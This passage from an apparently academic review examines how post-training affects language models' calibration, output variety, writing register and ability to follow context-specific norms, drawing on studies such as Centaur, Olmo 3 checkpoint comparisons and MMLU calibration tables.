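Post-training can also improve the prediction of behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by many of the researchers behind Psych-201, introduced Centaur, the fine-tuned Llama model from the SimBench comparison. Centaur was trained only to predict people's responses, using 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, its fit to people improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), twice the average loss from reasoning training. The loss of fit in ordinary assistants therefore comes from what developers train them to do, and is not inevitable when a base model is trained further.

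It is less certain how far such gains extend to new situations. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When tested on new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 did better than the best base model in the study, which had 14 billion parameters. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three did. The comparison puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, but it suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the experiments they had seen. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, also found that models trained on behavioural data often lag behind at predicting individuals, while general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people differ.

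Critics of Centaur suspected that models like it merely extend a person's sequence of choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by removing parts of the transcripts. Without the instructions, their models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over chance. When the researchers also replaced what the participant had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. So the models used the content of each trial as well as the earlier choices. But they made little use of the instructions, where an experimenter would normally explain who the other player is or what the occasion is.

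*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to any data with statistical regularities. Oh and Gobet agree that prediction is not explanation. They recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short. Base models could serve the same purpose in research on norms. If a base model can predict from a game's history when people will stop cooperating, the history contains that information. A tuned model that fails to predict it from the same history has either lost the connection or isn't using it.

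## What calibration studies show

Overconfidence may partly explain why tuned models predict people's choices badly. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly on factual questions, where a base model's probabilities usually match how often it is right and a tuned model's are often too high. This is good evidence that post-training changes something the base model had, but extending that conclusion to norms requires several more inferences.

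### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 70 per cent confidence in each, and 60 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compute

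ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. If the same model also gave 300 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 270 were right, the gap in that bin would be zero. Its ECE would be 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.025.

A model can have a low ECE while answering few questions correctly. On questions with four options, a model that gives each option 25 per cent is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. Near-uniform answers made some base models look representative in opinion surveys, and they could make a model look well calibrated too. But the base models in the main calibration studies answer far more questions correctly than they would by guessing, so near-uniform answers don't explain their good scores.

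Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, and adding a few solved examples improved their calibration further. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose that option too rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. Yet the base and tuned versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's exams.

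Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model tuned with human feedback. It seemed badly miscalibrated, but they largely fixed this by changing its temperature, a setting T that raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T. They set T to 2.5, which turns probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent into about 76 and 24. The same value worked on three different tests, which suggests that tuning had exaggerated the base model's preferences fairly evenly and left the information behind them intact. One would expect this if raters' taste for typical text had raised every probability to the same power. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature cannot fix.

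### Grouping answers by meaning

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for measuring a model's confidence because one letter stands for the whole answer. In ordinary text, a model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording reveals little about its confidence that the answer is Paris.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", its confidence is 70 per cent. They then checked whether the largest group's answer was correct. A model is semantically calibrated if that answer is correct on 70 per cent of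 the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Pretraining scores a model on tokens and never on groups of answers, so this kind of calibration needs an explanation. Suppose a base model is right on only 60 per cent of the questions where its largest group has a 70 per cent share. On those questions, it could lower its loss by about 0.03 bits on average if it made every wording of that group's answer less probable, until the share was 60 per cent. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

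The researchers next assume that, during pretraining, the model has already learned every such correction that is easy to learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, but they have only partial theoretical support for it.

A correction can be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust its first word, before the phrasing of the answer is fixed. It can do so only if its internal state already indicates how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". The state doesn't have to indicate whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this information at every point in its answer would need only a small extra computation to make the correction.

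They also tested this part of the theory directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Models whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also well calibrated.

### Three predictions

The theory predicts that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of math problems, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. Their calibration did not depend on how many questions they got right.

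The theory does not predict whether models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning will be calibrated, because these methods do not minimise the cross-entropy loss. In the experiments, many tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. To find out which stage was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

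Written-out reasoning (chain of thought) should also disturb calibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer before it starts. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated, and specifically underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer across 50 attempts was almost always right, although many attempts gave a different answer. The same models were well calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately. So a change in the prompt can make a base model lose its calibration without any fine-tuning.

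The Mistral result matters to the loss view because it separates preference fine-tuning from SFT, and it has some support from other models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that pretraining and SFT promote calibration, while DPO and common forms of reinforcement learning degrade it. In its experiments, more SFT after reinforcement learning restored a small Qwen3 model's calibration on seven tasks. As with the recovery that Dierking and colleagues achieved through further training, it is unclear how much the model had kept and how much it relearned.

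On factual questions, the narrowing of answers that makes a model overconfident can also make it right more often. But a model that always gives its most common answer is just as confident when that answer is wrong, so users can no longer rely on its confidence to spot errors.

### Six pairs of models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) examined how much of the loss of calibration comes from fine-tuning and how much from the chat template, the markup that separates user and assistant turns. They gave MMLU questions to six base models and their tuned versions, and tested the tuned versions with and without the template. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

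| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 68.1 to 71.8 per cent. It also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193, which more than tripled it. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error.

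Training therefore caused most of the damage, but the amount varied from about 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot show whether preference fine-tuning was the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes, which suggests that SFT isn't always as harmless as it was for Mistral-7B.

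Part of the overconfidence depended on whose answer the model was judging. Tuned models were on average between 16 and 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the assistant's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration without retraining. This fits the selection view, since some of the overconfidence comes from the role the prompt assigns. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the condolence note it has just written is suitable might therefore get a more cautious answer by pasting the note into a new conversation as their own draft.

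Base models were still better calibrated than tuned ones when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state a percentage for each option in turn, but both kinds were much less well calibrated than with token probabilities. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.55 for the tuned ones without the template. A base model may contain well-calibrated information about its answers and still be unable to report it.

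### Repeated answers from tuned models

A larger study suggests that tuning does not always harm calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions. Most of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, though Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options as they reasoned and kept much of the base models' calibration or improved on it.

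Müller and colleagues distinguish this polarisation from ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model might assign 95 per cent confidence to answers that are right 75 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent to answers that are right 65 per cent of the time. Its confidence still indicates which answers are more likely to be right, so changing the temperature can help. That information is lost when a model assigns 99.9 per cent to every answer. The ECE can miss polarisation, because it would be low if such a model happened to be right nearly all the time.

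Müller and colleagues then had tuned and reasoning models work through each question ten times and measured how often the final answers agreed. This agreement was well calibrated across models and tasks, even with long chains of reasoning. Using a similar method, Nakkiran and colleagues had found many tuned models miscalibrated, so the results appear to conflict. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately as right or wrong. They also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy as one of their main summary measures, and this correlation would be perfect even for a model that was always 10 points too confident.

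This experiment left out base models because they did not handle the long-form task well enough, so it cannot show that tuning preserved all of their calibration. But it does show that uncertainty can remain in a model even when its token probabilities are polarised. The apparent loss also depended heavily on the method of measurement in Hu and colleagues' work on opinion polls, where tuned models did much better when they stated percentages than when researchers read their token probabilities.

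### From facts to norms

All these tests use questions with one right answer, so when a model spreads its probability over several answers, the spread reflects uncertainty about which one is true. On a question of conduct, the same spread may mean that several answers are acceptable.

Kadavath and colleagues mention an example, suggested to them by Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 correct answers. A model that knew them all and chose among them evenly would always be right, but it would give each answer a probability of only about 1 per cent. It would therefore be extremely underconfident as measured by semantic calibration. The same could be true of a model that had mastered the condolence letter and varied its wording and content freely.

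Calibration can also miss the influence of context altogether. The invented refusals go in equal numbers to friends, directors and grieving families, and they use three openings. "Thank you for inviting me" is the most common overall, at 37 per cent. A model that ignores the host and gives the three openings their overall frequencies every time would be calibrated across the whole set. A model that recognises each host and always uses that host's most common opening would be overconfident, even though it responds to context.

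| Model | Confidence in its favourite opening | How often writers used that opening | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the host | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Always follows the host's usual opening | 100% | 83% | 0.17 |

The model that ignores the host is perfectly calibrated, although it offers condolences in 30 per cent of its letters to friends who are giving parties. The overconfident model never makes that mistake. ECE can therefore rise after tuning even if context-sensitive norms remain intact, and a base model can have a low ECE without having any such norms. The studies of factual questions do establish that base models keep graded uncertainty and that tuning often makes it harder to read.

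The theory behind semantic calibration supports the loss view better than the experiments do. It applies to any grouping of a model's outputs, so the groups could be kinds of refusal instead of factual answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also outline a version for several types of prompt, in which a model should be calibrated on each type separately if it can easily tell the types apart and predict its own answers. This would rule out the model that ignores the host and uses that opening 37 per cent of the time, because writers used it 20 per cent of the time with friends and 80 per cent with directors. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect a base model to adapt its letters to hosts that it can easily recognise.

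The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues gives less reason to expect calibration on unusual occasions, because it requires prompts that resemble the pretraining text. They would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, and a funeral custom that outsiders usually describe wrongly could cause the same problem. The theory also covers only the group of answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, since they consider calibration over every group too strong to expect in general. A model's probability for condolences could match how often people write them while its probabilities for other responses are badly wrong. Even a model perfectly calibrated to text would reflect what people write, which differs from what they do.

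### What a test of norms would need

Müller and colleagues restricted their study to structured questions because expected calibration error (ECE) requires an unambiguous label for each answer. They add that varied answers to an ambiguous question may reflect real uncertainty in the task rather than a fault in the model. Norms seldom provide unambiguous labels, so a calibration test for them would have to use the proportion of people who accept or choose each reply.

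For injunctive norms, the researchers could ask members of a particular community whether each reply suits the occasion. Suppose a model predicts that 70 per cent of members will find each of 100 condolence notes suitable, but on average 60 per cent do. The model is then overconfident by 10 points, as it was with the 100 factual answers. Each note would need many judges, because if the true figure is 60 per cent, the typical sampling error is about 5 points with 100 judges and 11 with 20.

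To test descriptive norms, the researchers would need the replies that many people sent to similar invitations, sorted by type. A single letter shows that one person offered condolences, but not whether nine in ten would have. Both tests must draw on the community whose norms are being studied.

The researchers would also have to score each kind of occasion separately, because otherwise a model that ignored the host could pass. Matched invitations would help, such as the two about the father's forty years at the firm, which differ only in "would love" and "would have loved". A model with the norm should predict that far more people would accept "tell him congratulations" as a reply to the first than to the second. Testing checkpoints from before and after preference fine-tuning would show whether tuning had weakened a norm and not just calibration about facts.

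## Where in training the variety goes

A tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give much the same reply every time. Researchers call this mode collapse when the model settles on a few answers although many would be acceptable. Many writers blame RLHF for it, and the loss view is correct only if they are at least partly right. Both the early history of the debate and a recent study of Olmo 3's checkpoints suggest that SFT can contribute as much as RLHF or more.

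### How RLHF came to take the blame

In 2022, an alignment researcher published a widely read post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. When prompted with the question of whether bugs are real, the model almost always generated a reply that the question had no single answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When prompted for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Davinci, an older base model, spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest.

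Simple overconfidence did not seem to explain all of this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before the answers became usefully varied. When the researcher rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model often still returned to the same ending. The post attributed these patterns to RLHF, and hardly anyone questioned that for months.

OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had rated highly, not with RLHF, and the researcher added a correction to the post. The comparison with davinci was also doubtful, because text-davinci-002 probably came from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

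A follow-up by other researchers compared code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The original post also described a story about a chatbot's lawyer in which the narrator kept walking out early. In the follow-up, the untuned davinci model had the narrator leave in six of ten attempts at a low temperature.

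A few prompts about random numbers also cannot rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety. One reader pointed out that a model's next word can be hard to predict even when all its stories end the same way. In an anecdote from OpenAI, a model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. Measuring the spread of next-token probabilities could easily miss that. The same reader found that text-davinci-003 persisted in writing rhyming verse far more than its predecessor did.

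The episode shows that SFT can produce behaviour that people had confidently attributed to RLHF. But preferences may still be part of the explanation, because raters had chosen the answers that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. A developer can train a model on people's preferences without a reward model or DPO by keeping only the answers those people like. To find out whether preferences narrowed a model, researchers therefore need to know where its training examples came from as well as which algorithm its developers used.

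*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different authors. Losing that ability is closer to losing norms than having a favourite number is, since an author's manner includes a sense of what suits the reader. But successive commercial models can differ in their data and training methods, so here too the trend does not identify a cause.

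### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 allows a better test because its developers released the checkpoints between training stages. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and used a separate network to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between these vectors, which is near 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and near 1 if they have little in common.

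Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
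| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for the largest loss of variety in both model lines, and preference fine-tuning had very little effect in the Think line. This is some evidence against the strict version of the view that preference fine-tuning erases context-sensitive norms.

The Instruct figures need some care, however, because that line did not start from the base model. Its SFT began from the Think model that had already been through SFT. Variety fell to 38 per cent of the base level after Think SFT, rose to 62 per cent after Instruct SFT, and then dropped to 39 per cent after DPO. So SFT removed variety in one case and restored some of it in the other. DPO removed less than the 62 points lost in Think SFT, but in Instruct it still removed more than a third of the variety that was left, compared with about a tenth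 in Think.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety less because Think had little left to lose. When a model is already narrow, the chosen and rejected answers both resemble what it would write anyway, so the training signal is weak. Instruct's preference data also differed from Think's, with longer conversations and some pairs judged by a GPT model. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model's state when DPO began.

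### Why the examples matter

Think and Instruct both went through SFT, but on different examples. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers for Think, while Instruct's answers came from a wider range of sources. A model that imitates two similar teachers should end up with about as little variety as the two have together. Similarly, Skobelev and colleagues' models became about as varied as the people whose survey answers they learned from.

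Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines how much variety a model loses. Their comparison supports only a correlation, because the Instruct examples also left out the written reasoning and the two lines had different starting points.

The teacher models make it harder to separate the effects of SFT from those of other methods. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning. If its post-training narrowed its answers, Think could have become narrower by imitating them, much as text-davinci-002 may have picked up the taste of the raters who chose its examples. One could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with answers from a tuned model and the other with answers from many different people.

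The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average, even without a KL penalty to keep them close to it. Reinforcement learning therefore need not narrow a model much. The kind of reward made some difference, since a version rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent and the versions rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

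RL-Zero used no preference data, though, so it does not test preference fine-tuning. Checking whether a sum is right does not reward a warm refusal over a brief one. The RL-Zero models also changed much less than the other lines did. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Models that changed so little would be expected to keep most of their variety. Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT first, would test the effect of preferences much better.

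Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers are so alike because it reasons before answering. They report that suppressing the reasoning did not restore variety, but the figures in their appendix are less clear-cut. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Suppressing the reasoning also made the summaries much worse, so errors may account for part of that increase. On questions about values, the distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102.

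### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Tuning can reduce variety by removing wrong answers, which is no loss. If a base model gives nine different wrong answers to a sum and a tuned model gives none, the tuned model's answers vary less because more of them are correct. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the spread of all answers with the spread of correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check correctness.

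Suppose the average distance among all 16 answers falls from 0.35 to 0.20, while the average distance among the correct ones falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Narrowing among correct answers accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 drop, or two-thirds, and removing mistakes accounts for the remaining third. In the actual results, the split varied greatly.

| Task | Share of the drop due to narrowing among correct answers |
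|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | under 10% |

IFEval is the closest of these to writing a letter, because its prompts leave most of the content open. It also has the weakest test of correctness, since a program can check whether a text meets a word limit but not whether it is good. Some of the apparent narrowing among correct answers may therefore be a loss of rambling ones.

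A user may get more useful variety even when the good answers become more alike. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* with 108 open-ended programming prompts, each describing the input a program would receive but not what the program should do with it. They collected 32 programs per prompt, counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and treated two valid programs as the same if their outputs always matched.

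Preference-tuned models produced more variety by this standard than SFT models did (d = 0.77), and both produced more than the base models. Among valid programs alone, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did (d = −1.31). The two findings are compatible. A model that writes 28 valid programs of 14 different kinds repeats itself more than one that writes 8 valid programs, all different, but it gives the user more to choose from.

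Tuned models also scored higher than base models on 100 creative-writing prompts, but that result depends more on the scoring method. A GPT model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and the researchers multiplied the two quality ratings by the pair's dissimilarity. For example, if quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while dissimilarity falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the score rises from about 0.23 to 0.32 even though the stories are much more alike. The GPT model may also give higher ratings to the kind of story tuned models write. Without the adjustment for quality, tuned models' stories were far less varied than base models'.

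Think lost the most variety on questions about values, whose answers no program can grade. On PRISM, a dataset that supplied prompts on contested subjects, the average distance fell by 78 per cent in both lines.

| Checkpoint | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| After SFT | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| After DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| Final | 0.091 | 0.090 |

Again, most of the variety was gone by the end of SFT, and in Instruct, DPO then removed about a third of what remained. A judge model preferred the final models' answers to the base model's more than 80 per cent of the time, so the base model's extra variety probably included many poor answers.

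The 78 per cent fall in distance does not measure how many viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether answers to the same prompt contradicted one another. Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected several real positions or just inconsistency. Answers can also become more alike because each one now sets out both sides, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2.

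### House style as register

Counting different words is a poor way to detect a house style, because a style involves grammar, vocabulary and content, which can change in opposite directions. After post-training, Think's stories used much more varied wording than the base model's (a score of 0.80 against 0.23), but their meanings became more alike. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared models' certainty about their choices with the variety of words in their explanations. Tuning reduced both on 52 per cent of questions in one comparison, for Qwen2.5 7B, but on only 32 per cent in another, for Llama 3.1 8B.

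In linguistics, a register is the kind of language people use in a type of situation, such as a lecture or a chat with a friend. Declining an invitation well depends largely on choosing the right one. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) studied register with 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. They counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, including passives, hedges and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development").

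The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The tuned versions, like GPT-4o, wrote in a dense style full of nouns. Tuned models used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 2 to 5 times the human rate. A simple classifier could tell the base models' texts from people's about 75 per cent of the time, while classifiers typically managed 93 to 98 per cent for the tuned models. The larger Llama was no closer to human style than the smaller one.

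This is some of the best evidence for the loss view, because the texts came from different situations and the models had a long sample of the style they were meant to match. Base models had an advantage, since pretraining teaches them to continue documents. But a tuned model given 500 words of informal speech and told to keep the same tone should have all the context it needs.

The average rates do not show whether the tuned models had stopped distinguishing between registers. In this invented example, the figures are nominalisations per 1,000 words.

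| Writer | Academic articles | Film scripts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Shifted model | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Flattened model | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both models use nominalisations at twice the human rate. The shifted model overuses them in every genre but still uses four times as many in articles as in scripts, as people do, whereas the flattened model no longer varies its rate by genre. Reinhart and colleagues' main figures combine the genres, so they don't distinguish shifting from flattening. Their vocabulary results suggest some flattening. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23 per cent of its texts and "amidst" in 27 per cent, and Reinhart and colleagues judge such words unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in news or academic writing.

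*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares how much a model's text differs from a person's with how much two consecutive passages by the same person normally differ. The paper makes this comparison because human writing is uneven, so a model that always kept to the average style would still imitate it poorly.

Tuned models can also impose their register on other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make only minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Edits like the models' could remove much of the "I" and "you" from a letter of condolence. The experiment did not include base models, so it does not show which stage of training produced this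 tendency.

Reinhart and colleagues couldn't tell which stage was responsible either, because Meta had not published enough about how it tuned Llama. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how instruction tuning and RLHF affect grammatical variety. It compares older base models with newer tuned ones, which mixes the effects of tuning with those of several years of other changes.

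### A study that found no significant difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) appears to contradict Reinhart and colleagues. Mahapatra finds no significant difference between base models and their tuned versions, and concludes that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". Mahapatra describes the study as covering 17 models, but four are small models trained for the study to test a remedy, and the other 13 include only four pairs of base and tuned models.

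Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each model's rate by the rate in a large sample of human text. A ratio of 1 means the model used a feature as often as people do. The table gives the average ratio for each pair.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
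| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A high p-value means that chance could have produced a difference this large, which is not evidence that tuning has no effect. The test was also unlikely to detect an effect. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as people, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of its average. When one of 24 features varies this much, even a thirteenfold increase in the average is not statistically significant. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

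The choice of prompts matters more for context-sensitive norms. All 15 prompts asked for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and climate change. People presumably use headings and "in conclusion" more often in essays than in text in general, so even a model that wrote essays exactly as people do would have ratios far from 1. Mahapatra similarly argues that much of the apparent style comes from asking models for formal explanations. A study of one register also cannot show whether a model can change register, and Mahapatra lists the restriction to expository English as a limitation.

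The model that used "delve into" most, at 178 times the human rate, was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which counts against blaming tuning for everything. Some of what readers recognise as a chatbot's voice may come from web essays, or from chatbot text in the pretraining data. The high rate may also be an accident of repetition, which is common in base models. In Reinhart and colleagues' study, one base model seemed to overuse the name Deborah, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times.

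### Variety within a prompt and between situations

Like the opinion surveys, most of these studies measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other, not how its answers change with the situation. Information theory separates the two. If S is the situation and Y is the reply,

H(Y) = H(Y|S) + I(S;Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of all the replies together. H(Y|S) is the average entropy of the replies within each situation, and I(S;Y) is the mutual information between situation and reply. The table applies these measures to the invented refusals. It assumes equal numbers of friends, directors and grieving families, and three possible openings.

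| Writer | Variety within a situation, H(Y\|S) | Dependence on the situation, I(S;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Model that always uses each host's most common opening | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Model that always writes "Thank you for inviting me" | 0 | 0 |
| Model that ignores the host and copies the overall frequencies | 1.58 bits | 0 |

A researcher who collects 16 answers to each prompt and measures their spread can't tell the second row from the third, even though one of these models follows the norm more strictly than people do and the other has no norm for hosts at all. Olmo 3 loses variety within a prompt, which is compatible with either model or with anything in between.

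Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF also made answers to different prompts more alike. That result is closer to what the loss view predicts, but it could also arise if the model used the same polite format everywhere while still giving condolences only to the bereaved. To test the loss view, researchers have to use prompts that call for different conduct and compare the part of the answer that ought to change.

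Variety across prompts can also mislead in the other direction. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put open-ended survey questions to tuned models 200 times each. When asked for the top policy priority with a fixed prompt, Qwen2.5 7B gave answers about as varied as an even choice among 8 options. Changing spacing and punctuation made no difference, but drawing each prompt at random from ten paraphrases of the question raised this to the equivalent of 63 options. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and on one question paraphrasing slightly reduced its variety.

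With ten equally common paraphrases, differences in wording can multiply the effective number of options by at most ten. For Qwen, that number rose about eightfold. If Qwen was about as narrow on each paraphrase as on the original prompt, the paraphrases must have produced almost entirely different sets of answers. A measure of variety across prompts would score Qwen highly, even though all ten prompts asked the same thing.

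## Whether a fine-tuned model can still follow a different norm when told to

A model that gives 16 similar answers to one prompt may still answer differently when told to. Researchers can check this by stating a norm in the prompt, or showing examples of it, and seeing whether the reply follows it.

If a fine-tuned model can still follow a different norm when told to, tuning has changed only its default. A model that no longer can, but could before tuning, has lost some in-context steerability. Testing for this therefore requires comparing the model with its earlier version, using prompts that both can use. The loss can also be partial, since a model might need three sentences of explanation where one used to be enough.

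### Recalling a skill and overriding a habit

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples of translated sentences show a model that it should translate, which it can already do. Examples of one person's emails give it information it could not have had before, about how that person writes. They call the first use capability elicitation and reserve the term in-context steerability for the second, in which the model has to override its prior expectations with new information.

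A strong prior makes it harder for a model to switch to a different norm. For example, a model might start with odds of 4 to 1 that a user wants a warm refusal rather than a brief one, and each terse email the user shows it might be four times as likely to come from someone who prefers brief refusals. One email makes the odds even, and a second makes the brief refusal the better guess. If tuning has raised the starting odds to 1,000 to 1, the model needs five emails to reach the same conclusion, even though it weighs each one correctly.

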